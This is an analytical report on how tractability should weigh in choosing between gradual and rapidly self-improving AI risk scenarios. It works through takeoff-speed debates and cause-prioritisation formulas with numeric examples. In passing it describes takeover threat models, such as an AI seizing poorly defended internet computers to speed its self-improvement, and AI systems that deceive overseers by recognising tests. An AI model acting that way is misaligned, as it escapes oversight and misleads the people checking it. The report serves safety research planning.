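# How tractability should weigh in prioritising AI risk scenarios

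## The argument from tractability and the scenarios it compares

Nobody knows which course AI development will take, so researchers trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have to choose which possible futures to prepare for, and some are much easier to work on than others. Suppose a group has five researchers and money for three years. It could study a future in which AI improves step by step over a decade. Each new system would resemble the one before, so experiments on present systems would probably teach the group something about later ones. Or it could study a future in which AI systems redesign themselves and surpass human ability within weeks. It is hard even to say what a useful experiment on that future would be, so the group would study it badly, though it could study the step-by-step future well.

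According to the argument from tractability, the group should prioritise scenarios in which AI progresses gradually over those in which it rapidly improves itself. Tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort would be expected to solve, and proponents consider it high for gradual progress and close to zero for rapid self-improvement. However, people in the field describe the two kinds of scenario inconsistently, and some scenarios fit both descriptions.

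### Scenarios, risk factors and self-improvement

An AI risk scenario describes one possible course of AI development in enough detail that people can ask what would go wrong and what would help. A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely or worse without being a catastrophe itself. For example, a race between two AI companies harms nobody directly, but it gives both a reason to cut their safety tests short. The same risk factor can be present in many scenarios, so a researcher who sets one scenario aside has not dealt with its risk factors.

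Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In a gradual trajectory, this transition takes years or longer and has no sudden jumps, so people can watch what happens and respond. In a fast takeoff, it takes days, weeks or months, with or without a sudden jump.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term both to an AI that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. This definition also covers AI systems that write code and run experiments inside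 a company, which is already happening. The AI developer Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026).

Good called what might follow an "intelligence explosion". GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, uses the phrase for a period in which years of AI progress happen within months or less. Self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may make the next harder to find, causing the loop to run slowly or stop. AI researchers still disagree about whether such an explosion is possible (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

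Self-improvement is a process that can occur in many scenarios, and there is a good case for counting it as a risk factor. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, it may speed up the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond.

### From one sudden explosion to gradual pictures

Much of the early discussion of AI risk centred on a single AI system suddenly becoming far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this scenario in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He reasoned that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, the process should either peter out or run away, and he called the runaway outcome "FOOM". He thought steady progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the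 right strength. He also expected a jump at the point where an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do it. Even without a brilliant insight, a system that improves too slowly to matter might start a runaway process by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet and using their hardware.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the likelihood of such a takeoff was one of their main subjects (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradual side and thought a continuous acceleration more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first, and that version would already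 transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats him as the heir to Hanson's side of the debate. Many researchers have since moved towards expecting a gradual takeoff.

That shift made the argument from tractability relevant by giving researchers other scenarios to choose from. While a sudden explosion was more or less the only scenario under discussion, a researcher who saw no hope of studying it had no alternative to work on.

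### How fast, and with or without a jump

In the 2008 picture, self-improvement, great speed and a sudden jump all come together, and the habit of treating them as one thing has outlived the picture. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in an online reference wiki, gives slow, soft and gradual takeoff as other names for continuous takeoff. Yet how long a takeoff lasts is one question, and whether it contains a jump is another. Duration is a matter of calendar time. A jump is a point at which a single system comes out far more capable than anything before it, well off the trend that past progress would have led people to expect. All four combinations are conceivable:

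| | No sudden jump | A sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Years or longer** | Gradual trajectory | No settled name; for instance, one project leaps ahead and then waits years for new chip factories |
| **Days, weeks or months** | Fast takeoff, through a feedback loop that runs smoothly but quickly | Fast takeoff, as Yudkowsky pictured it in 2008 |

The forum writer Raemon complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that people were using "slow" to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI tools speed up AI research from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end.

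Even the length of a takeoff depends on what one measures. On a common definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a future in which AI develops slowly but the takeoff fails this test, because AI has no major effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it.

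Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, gives an example of progress that is continuous and still very fast. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. In his model, the transition took about twelve years with human investment alone, and about five years when AI systems did a growing part of the research. When he ran the model many times over a range of uncertain inputs, the median fell to about three years, and the transition took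 under ten months in a tenth of the runs.

All of that happens before takeoff, if takeoff means the passage from human level upwards. Davidson guessed that this passage would take less than a year, because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, while the efficiency of AI software was already doubling roughly once a year. So the model yields a fast takeoff without a jump, and the speed comes from AI doing AI research. Davidson assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, so the model is no evidence that they will, but it does show that continuous improvement is compatible with a takeoff of months.

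The underlying mathematics is simple, and Yudkowsky used it himself. If a constant force improves a system, its capability $y$ grows in a straight line, $y = mt$, where $t$ is time and $m$ is a constant rate. If the system's capability is what drives the improvement, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

when capability starts at 1. It is the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. The equation alone leaves the speed open. With $m$ at 0.1 per year, capability doubles about every seven years; with $m$ at 50 per year, it doubles about every five days. Neither curve contains a jump. Yudkowsky suspected that the real curve would be steeper than an exponential, but a steeper curve can also pass smoothly through every level on the way up.

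*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes that AI automation of research could set off accelerating growth through a feedback loop. It also assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that there will be no large jumps in capability *given continuous inputs* of computation and research effort. The two assumptions are compatible because the second is conditional on inputs. If AI systems do the research, research effort can multiply within months, and capability can rise just as steeply while keeping its usual relation to effort. "Continuous or self-improving" is therefore a poor way to divide possible futures, since a future can easily be both.

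The speed and continuity of a takeoff matter to different kinds of safety work. Governance work depends on speed, because governments need time to draft laws and negotiate agreements. Using one generation of AI to make the next one safe depends mostly on the steps between generations being small. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that continuity improves the odds of such bootstrapping even if takeoff is relatively fast. A fast takeoff without a jump allows less time than a gradual one but still has small steps, so some research on gradual trajectories may carry over to it.

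### The argument in four steps

The argument from tractability can now be put in numbered form. "Rapid self-improvement" here means recursive self-improvement that leads to a fast takeoff.

1. Useful research on gradual trajectories is feasible now.
2. Useful research on rapid self-improvement is not.
3. Effort should go where it achieves most.
4. So effort should go to gradual trajectories, and rapid self-improvement may be neglected.

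Premise 1 would be false if the AI systems in a gradual takeoff turned out so unlike present ones that only research done during the takeoff was useful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lends this some plausibility by raising the possibility that most of the useful safety work will happen during the takeoff, when researchers can experiment on very powerful systems. The chance to watch and respond makes a gradual trajectory attractive to work on, but it is also a reason to leave some of the work until later.

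Premise 2 would be false if researchers could already learn how the feedback loop is likely to behave, or could prepare measures that still help when it runs fast. Yudkowsky's view gives the premise some support, since he doubted in *Hard Takeoff* that any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively. He still made qualitative predictions, however, so he evidently thought the subject was open. Davidson has since attempted a quantitative prediction, with mixed success because he considered any gap in effective compute from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible.

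Premise 3 would be false if people ought to maintain some minimum of preparation against every serious danger, whatever else the same effort could achieve. Someone who rejects any such minimum will find the premise close to a truism, but it then supports the argument less than it seems to, because premises 1 and 2 are only about what is feasible. What effort achieves also depends on how likely a scenario is, how much is at stake and how many people are already working on it. For example, solving a twentieth of one problem does more good than solving a fifth of another if the first problem matters more than four times as much.

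The argument depends heavily on how literally one takes the "not" in premise 2. If research on rapid self-improvement achieves nothing at all, there is no point in spending effort on it now, however high the stakes. If it achieves a little, the stakes and probabilities matter again, and the argument needs numbers that its premises do not supply.

Step 4 contains two separate conclusions, one about where the next researcher should go and one about whether a subject can do without researchers altogether. These may be equivalent in practice for a group of five, but a field of hundreds can concentrate on gradual trajectories and still leave a few people to work on self-improvement. The argument also omits a drawback of neglecting self-improvement altogether. AI systems can do AI research within a gradual trajectory too, so researchers who ignore self-improvement risk misunderstanding the scenario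 they have chosen to study.

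## What tractability measures and how much it varies

A group deciding where to put its next researcher needs to know how much less tractable research on rapid self-improvement is than research on gradual trajectories. The usual measure of tractability comes from people who compare charitable causes. It suggests that most problems differ less in tractability than one might expect, but rapid self-improvement may be one of the exceptions.

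### Three ratios that multiply to good done per dollar

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the framework around 2013. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, he did so at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. He judged causes informally by how important, tractable and uncrowded they were.

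Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at a quantitative version in late 2014 while trying to work out what research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is (*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*). His formula turned out to have three parts that matched the informal ones, which he took as some evidence that the informal version was sound. The careers charity 80,000 Hours sets out the version it uses in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, and still compares problems mainly in this way.

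Each factor is a ratio:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a denominator and once in a numerator, so they cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The formula works equally well with an extra researcher in place of the dollar.

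Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 50,000 lives. People already spend $10 million a year on it, and a 1% increase in spending would solve another 0.1% of it. A donor who gives $100,000 raises spending by 1% and so saves 50 lives. Now suppose a second problem is equally important and ten times as tractable, but people already spend $1 billion a year on it. The same $100,000 raises spending there by only 0.01%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and saves 5 lives. The donation therefore does more good when it goes to the less tractable problem.

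Tractability alone therefore cannot rank problems. A high value means that a given percentage increase in effort solves a large share of the problem, but the problem may be unimportant and the increase may be far more than anyone can achieve. A researcher who joins a field of five increases its effort by 20%, while one who joins a field of five thousand increases it by 0.02%. The argument from tractability compares futures only on tractability, the middle ratio.

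In practice, people usually express tractability per doubling of effort. 80,000 Hours adopted this definition in 2017 to replace a qualitative score. A doubling might reduce the harm by 10% to 100% if progress on a problem is easy, but solve only another 1% if progress is slow. A project with a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as one that is certain to solve a tenth of it. This matters for AI risk because much of the research might turn out either to work or to be useless.

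### Why each doubling might solve a similar share

The formula is most useful when returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same further share of the problem. Let $R$ be the total effort spent so far and $S$ the expected share of the problem solved. Returns are logarithmic if

$$S = k \ln R + c, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{dS}{dR} = \frac{k}{R}$$

for some constants $k$ and $c$. If solving the whole problem is worth $B$, an extra dollar does $B \times k \times 1/R$ of good. The three terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) runs the same derivation in the other direction: if importance and tractability stay constant, total impact has to grow with the logarithm of the resources spent. Under this rule a doubling solves $k \ln 2$, or about $0.69k$, whether it takes a field from five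 researchers to ten or from five hundred to a thousand.

Why would returns follow this pattern? One reason is ignorance. Cotton-Barratt began from questions such as how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence, where the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Suppose that people have spent $z$ on a problem without solving it, and that they give it a probability $p$ of being solved by the time total spending reaches $y$. If they have no idea where between $z$ and $y$ the solution lies, they can spread the probability evenly over the doublings in between. In that case

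$$k = \frac{p}{\ln(y/z)}$$

Suppose a problem has an even chance of being solved by the time people have put in a thousand times as much effort as they have today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling carries a 5% chance of success. If the even chance comes only after a millionfold increase, there are about twenty doublings and each carries 2.5%. So a thousandfold error in estimating the effort required changes tractability by a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, and thought this fortunate because estimating the effort a problem will need involves so much guesswork.

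He used the same reasoning to roughly estimate the value of fusion research. He assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that the chance of success is 50% by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. With annual spending as a proxy for effort to date, the formula gives $1{,}000 \times 0.5 / (5 \times 4.6)$, or about $22 of benefit per dollar. The figures are illustrative, but changing the hundredfold to ten-thousandfold would only halve the answer, whereas a tenfold error in the benefit would change it tenfold.

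The other reason applies to a field with many separate problems. If their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and people solve the easy ones first, then each further tenfold increase in effort produces roughly the same number of solutions. Cotton-Barratt also modelled people who know nothing about difficulty and work on every problem at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the return on extra effort fell by a factor of about 1.4 as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. Under logarithmic returns it would have halved. With 200 problems, and so a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. Returns are therefore close to logarithmic when difficulty varies a lot, but less so when the field is running out of problems.

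Some evidence suggests that real fields behave like this. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that spending on drug development in the United States has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed roughly steady, though he allowed that this may have other causes too. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviews data on computer chips, agriculture, health and other fields, and finds considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant progress, at least on one common measure. This supports diminishing returns in general but does not establish their exact shape.

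Young fields may well be different. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of its total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. With square-root returns, each dollar still achieves less than the last, but each doubling of spending achieves about 41% more than the doubling before it. The number of first-rate contributors is a crude measure of progress, but research on self-improvement is a young field, and if it follows the square-root pattern, its first few doublings will be a poor guide to what later ones could achieve.

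### Kwa's hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses logarithmic returns to estimate how much two problems are likely to differ in tractability. Kwa imagines one person who thinks cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B, and another who agrees but suggests that A might be 100 times less tractable, which would remove most of A's advantage. Kwa thinks the second person's claim is much bolder than it sounds.

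Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling, so it needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved at all are at least that tractable. For example, he thinks that with 1,000 times the present effort, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A single doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important, neglected problems like that are rare. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline on either side, a hundredfold range.

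The upper limit is firm, since nobody can solve more than the whole of a problem. The lower limit rests on a judgement about what a thousandfold increase could do, a judgement that is easier to accept for small fields. A field could conceivably grow from 5 researchers to 5,000, and that would probably achieve something, but growth from 100,000 to 100 million is unrealistic, and people have little basis for guessing the result.

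A commenter on Kwa's post asked whether he was assuming his conclusion. Kwa replied that he assumes only that a problem's tractability stays about the same as more people work on it, and derives from this that different problems have similar tractability. The derivation also depends on the judgement about a thousandfold increase, because logarithmic returns are compatible with any value of $k$, however small.

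In another exchange under the post, that judgement depended on whether the person working on the problem could still find new approaches. The example was a high-school student who had spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty and failed. One commenter thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, because the student might find a trick. Another thought a lower figure was reasonable if the student had tried every available tool and could not learn new ones. Research on AI looks more like the case in which the student can keep learning, because each new generation of systems gives researchers something new to examine.

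Kwa sets his range beside the spans in the scoring system that 80,000 Hours uses, in which two points stand for a factor of ten:

| Factor | Scores | What the scores cover | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (importance) | 0 to 16 | Cutting extinction risk by 0.0000001% up to 10% | Eight orders of magnitude |
| Neglectedness | 0 to 12 | Annual spending of $100 billion down to $100,000 or less | Six orders of magnitude |
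| Solvability (tractability) | 0 to 8 | 0.01% up to 100% of the problem solved per doubling | Four orders of magnitude |

These are the limits of a scoring scale, so they show the range its designers thought they might need, not how much real problems differ. Kwa would narrow the last row further, to two or three orders of magnitude for the problems that people spend time analysing.

Showing that self-improvement research is 100 times less tractable would be a serious argument against prioritising it. But a hundredfold difference is only four points on the scale, and 80,000 Hours treats a total difference of three points or less as a close call. So even two problems at opposite ends of Kwa's range are only one point beyond a close call when everything else is equal. A difference in neglectedness can easily cancel that out. If research on rapid self-improvement is 30 times less tractable but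 has a thirtieth as many people working on it, one more researcher solves the same share of either problem.

### The exceptions, and whether self-improvement is one of them

Kwa allows for problems that fall far outside the range. Some have returns that are far from logarithmic. His example is a heap of rubbish in a back garden, where each load costs about the same to haul away, so measuring progress per dollar makes more sense than measuring it per doubling. Returns can also be flat at first. A commenter gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, because nobody can distribute a vaccine to billions of people for that amount, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

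Other problems may have no solution, or none that anyone knows how to look for. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs in his time worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any amount of money. "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack," Hamming said. His use of "important" differs from its meaning in the three-factor framework, where antigravity has enormous importance and almost no tractability. Kwa adds that a would-be teleportation researcher might do best to study a branch of physics that could one day lead to a suitable theory, but that this indirect route is unlikely to work.

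Cotton-Barratt's version allows for similar cases. A perpetual motion machine has a minuscule probability $p$ of ever working. Travel to other stars may well be possible, but it would clearly take far more than one more doubling of effort, so it is wrong to spread the probability of success evenly from today onwards.

Making rapid self-improvement go well does not seem to belong with any of these. No known law of nature rules out success, and people can prepare for several possible takeoff speeds without knowing which one they will get. If humans could not control a system far more intelligent than themselves under any circumstances, the problem would be insoluble, but this would count equally against gradual trajectories, which also lead to such systems, only later.

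A more plausible worry is that returns are far from logarithmic. If a powerful system can find any gap in its safeguards, a safeguard that is nine-tenths complete may be worth very little, and most of the value comes with the last piece. But as long as nobody knows how much work remains, the next doubling of effort is still useful because it might finish the job. Putting fast takeoff in the same class as star travel would require good evidence that the work is far from finished.

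The lack of a plan of attack is closest to what proponents of the argument mean, since they complain that nobody can describe a useful experiment. Some people who take fast takeoff very seriously also report this lack. A commenter on Kwa's post cites Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. But Bensinger was talking about AI risk in general, so his remark gives no reason to prefer gradual trajectories.

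Unlike the physicists in Hamming's examples, who had no weak form of teleportation to study in the laboratory, AI researchers can study systems that already do part of the research that produces their successors. Davidson's takeoff model, though uncertain, is a plan of attack on the question of speed. Having no plan is also temporary, because thinking of approaches is part of the work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a problem-solver who brainstorms approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Failure is then ambiguous, since the problem may be hard or the approaches may have been bad.

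Only some parts of the problem therefore meet Hamming's criterion. Nobody has a convincing plan for controlling what emerges after many rounds of self-redesign, but people do have plans for estimating how fast those rounds might happen. If work on estimating the speed helps at all with control, tractability is low rather than zero.

### Four complaints behind the word "intractable"

People who call a problem intractable may mean that nobody knows how to start on it. One example is guaranteeing that an AI system will keep its original goals after it has redesigned itself many times by methods its designers cannot follow. Nobody has proposed a convincing research programme for achieving this, and adding researchers would not necessarily produce one, because they would first have to find a way to start.

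Or they may mean that nobody can check progress. Suppose a company develops a training method to stop AI systems from deceiving their overseers. An honest system can get the same test results as one that behaves well only because it has recognised the test, so the researchers may have solved the problem and be unable to tell. This makes their work hard to steer and tractability hard to estimate, but it does not mean that tractability is low.

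Lack of time can also make a problem intractable. Diplomats know roughly how to negotiate a treaty that limits the training of very powerful systems and requires inspections of data centres. But they could not finish one during a six-week takeoff, and doubling their number in week three would hardly help. The same work might succeed if done several years earlier. Such a problem can be quite tractable now and hopeless later, so a single figure for its tractability is misleading without a date.

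Finally, the research may succeed but go unused. Companies racing each other might not adopt a training method that makes AI systems safer but doubles their cost. Whether that counts as low tractability depends on how one defines the problem. If the problem is to find the method, the researchers have solved it. But if it is to make deployed systems safe, most of the work remains, and further funding should probably go to regulation or to making the method cheaper.

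The claim that research on rapid self-improvement is infeasible depends on the first of these complaints, that nobody knows how to start. But much of the alarm about a fast takeoff comes from the shortage of time, which is not evidence that people can't begin work today. Unverifiable progress and unused results are also obstacles in a slow takeoff. Researchers would have longer to discover a mistake, but a well-hidden deception can survive many rounds of testing, and companies can ignore an expensive safety method for years.

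### Criticisms of the framework

The formula fails for a problem that nobody works on, because any effort is then an infinite percentage increase. That is only a quirk of arithmetic, but a problem can also be too neglected to be a good choice in practice. A commenter on Kwa's post had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money. A new field may also need shared tools and a few experienced people before extra researchers can do much, so returns to added effort increase at first.

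80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, though it expects this to be more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. It adds that the first people to study a problem learn whether it is solvable, which is valuable in itself and can bring others in. This is a reasonable answer for research on self-improvement, where a few early results could show whether more work is worthwhile. It is less convincing where a field may be empty because competent people looked at the problem and left. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this, calling neglectedness a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

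Some critics argue more broadly that neglectedness doesn't belong in the formula at all. The percentage increase in resources cancels out, so any other quantity could replace it and the result would still be good done per dollar. Neglectedness is meant to capture diminishing returns, but how quickly returns diminish differs from field to field. Very large problems have more easy work left in them. People do not always choose the most useful tasks, so a newcomer who chooses well may find plenty to do even in a crowded field. Some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield almost nothing until the last step, so every hour of necessary work is equally valuable, whether it comes first or last. Critics particularly dislike treating a large existing budget, such as the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government was spending on climate change, as a drawback in itself.

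Defenders can reply that the formula is true because its terms cancel, and that its purpose is to split one hard guess into easier ones. Few people can say how much of the AI safety problem another $1,000 would solve, but people can estimate somewhat better what the field spends and what it might achieve with twice as much. The critics are right about problems that produce benefits only once solved, if people know how much work the solution needs. If they do not, each doubling of resources has some chance of completing the solution, and the expected returns can be logarithmic even though the actual ones arrive all at once. Neglectedness is best seen as a stand-in for the slope of returns until someone has better information about it.

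Other critics would skip the framework and estimate the value of concrete interventions directly, because people fund projects and a problem's boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. An advocate could define the problem as "helping this one poor person" and call it extremely neglected because nobody is working on it. 80,000 Hours warns of a milder version of this effect, in which malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it.

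A commenter on Kwa's post applied the point to AI with the example of a researcher who will solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, after twenty years of work. The researcher's work today has the same value whether one calls the problem "alignment" or "the piece of alignment that will be finished tomorrow". But alignment as a whole is enormously more important than that piece, so it must be correspondingly less tractable. Similarly, "rapid self-improvement" can look hopeless as a single problem, while "measuring how much AI systems speed up AI research" looks like an ordinary project.

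Direct estimates are clearly better where good data exist, and 80,000 Hours agrees. It adds that they are extremely hard to make for original research, political advocacy and fields where nobody knows of an effective intervention. Most work on AI risk falls into at least one of these groups. The two methods can still be combined, using the three factors to find roughly where to look and a comparison of actual projects to decide what to do. This would also improve the argument from tractability by replacing a claim about two whole futures with claims about particular pieces of research.

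MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a more general version for problems whose returns are constant or increasing. According to the EA Forum entry, they replace neglectedness with a factor that describes how existing work on a problem affects the value of further work. This factor is roughly the progress made by the next unit of work divided by the average progress per unit. For the heap of rubbish, it equals one at every stage because each load takes the same amount of work. They call this factor "leverage", but in discussions of AI scenarios that word usually means a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes about, regardless of how likely the scenario is. Someone could know exactly how returns on a problem change with more work without knowing how much a strategy would achieve in any particular scenario. From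 here on, this report uses "leverage" only in the sense tied to scenarios.

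## Weighing scenarios by probability and marginal effect

Charity evaluators designed the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness to compare causes such as malaria and factory farming, which will both still exist next year whichever one a donor supports. A fast takeoff and a gradual trajectory, however, are alternative accounts of the same event, so at most one will happen. Anyone who uses the framework to choose between them has to consider how probable each one is and be careful about whose effort to count.

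### How scenarios differ from causes

Research that helps only in a fast takeoff is useless if the takeoff is gradual, so its value must be multiplied by the probability of a fast one. This is a reason to discount unlikely scenarios, but not to plan only for the likeliest one. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, which imply a 28% chance that AI transforms the world during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for some later time. A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it is the likeliest, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

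The discount is often mild. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book project therefore keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, a 20% loss will frequently not change the ranking.

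People can also change how likely each scenario is, whereas a donor who supports bed nets does not change whether factory farming exists. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe in a gradual trajectory and a 40% chance in a fast takeoff, and that a fast takeoff has a probability of 20%. An agreement that slows automated AI research might reduce that probability to 15%. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe then rises by $0.05 \times (0.8 - 0.4)$, or two percentage points. Safety research for a fast takeoff would have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that scenario from 40% to 50% to do as much good. The agreement is worth more if the prospects in a fast takeoff are worse, so pessimism about research on fast takeoff strengthens the case for making one less likely.

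The boundaries between scenarios are drawn for convenience. If someone divides the gradual trajectory into ten versions with a probability of 8% each, a project that helps equally in all ten will look a tenth as valuable as it is unless they add up its benefits across the versions. Dividing scenarios works best where they call for different work.

### The value of one more unit of effort

The relevant quantity for a scenario is the total effort people will have made by the danger point, the moment when the world needs a solution. Unlike current spending on a cause, this can't be looked up, because most of the effort may still lie in the future.

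Let $p$ be the probability of the scenario, $V$ the stakes (the good done by solving its safety problem if the scenario comes about), and $R$ the total effort by the danger point. Under logarithmic returns, one more unit of effort raises the chance of a solution by about $k/R$, where $k$ stands for tractability, so

$$\text{value of one more unit} = p \times V \times k \times \frac{1}{R}$$

Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) derives essentially this rule for AI safety.

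The divisor includes work that nobody has done yet, because the outcome depends on all the work done before the danger point. Suppose 50 researcher-years have gone into the safety of a fast takeoff so far and another 50 will follow before that point. A researcher who works on it this year makes the final total 101 instead of 100, and she changes the outcome only if 101 is enough and 100 is not. Most research has no such deadline. If she doesn't do the work, somebody else probably will later, so her contribution is to bring the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt counts this as the main benefit in his general model of research funding. When there is a deadline, an earlier solution does extra good only if the later one would have come too late.

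The numbers in this example are illustrative. A fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and a gradual trajectory 0.8, and the stakes are equal. Work on the fast case is a tenth as tractable, so doubling the effort has a 1% chance of solving the problem in the fast case and a 10% chance in the gradual case. The gradual case will receive 100 times as much effort in total, because people will have years to notice the danger and respond.

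| | Fast takeoff | Gradual trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stakes, $V$ | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of solution per doubling | 1% | 10% |
| Tractability, $k$ | 0.0144 | 0.144 |
| Total effort by the danger point, $R$ | 100 researcher-years | 10,000 researcher-years |
| Value of one more researcher-year | 29 in a million | 12 in a million |

The next researcher does 2.5 times as much good by working on the fast takeoff, even though it is less likely and much less tractable. If the gradual case will receive only 1,000 researcher-years, ten times as many as the fast case, a further year there is worth about 115 in a million, four times as much as a year on the fast case. The two are equally good when the gradual case receives 40 times as many researcher-years as the fast case, because it is four times as likely and ten times as tractable.

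So anyone who accepts both these probabilities and the argument from tractability must also believe that the gradual case will attract less than 40 times as much effort. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about how governments, companies and researchers will behave, and the difficulty of the research is no evidence for it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody knows $R$ for either scenario, and this uncertainty affects the comparison. An extra researcher-year does far more good if the total turns out to be small, so the right quantity to average is $1/R$, as Cotton-Barratt points out. Suppose the gradual case will receive either 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, with equal probability. The average of $1/R$ is then the same as if the total were certain to be about 2,000, which is only 20 times the effort in the fast case, and the gradual case is twice as good a use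 of the extra year. Using the mean of $R$, which is 50,500 or about 500 times the effort in the fast case, would wrongly favour the fast case by a wide margin. If the effort that the gradual case will attract is harder to predict than the effort before a fast takeoff, comparing two best guesses will therefore be biased towards the fast case.

The rule also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress follows the square root of effort, as Wagner-Döbler's study of young fields suggests it might, the effect of one more unit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{R}$, so a hundredfold difference in effort counts only tenfold. With the other figures in the table unchanged, the gradual case comes out four times better, and the break-even ratio rises from 40 to 1,600. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic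 by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns to GiveWell's giving with an exponent of 0.375, which would make a hundredfold difference in effort count less than sixfold. This shows how much the choice of curve can matter, though GiveWell's curve is probably a poor guide to research of unknown difficulty, because GiveWell mostly supports programmes whose costs and effects are fairly well known. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* raises the possibility that returns to altruistic work sometimes increase, in which case the crowded scenario could be the better place for a newcomer.

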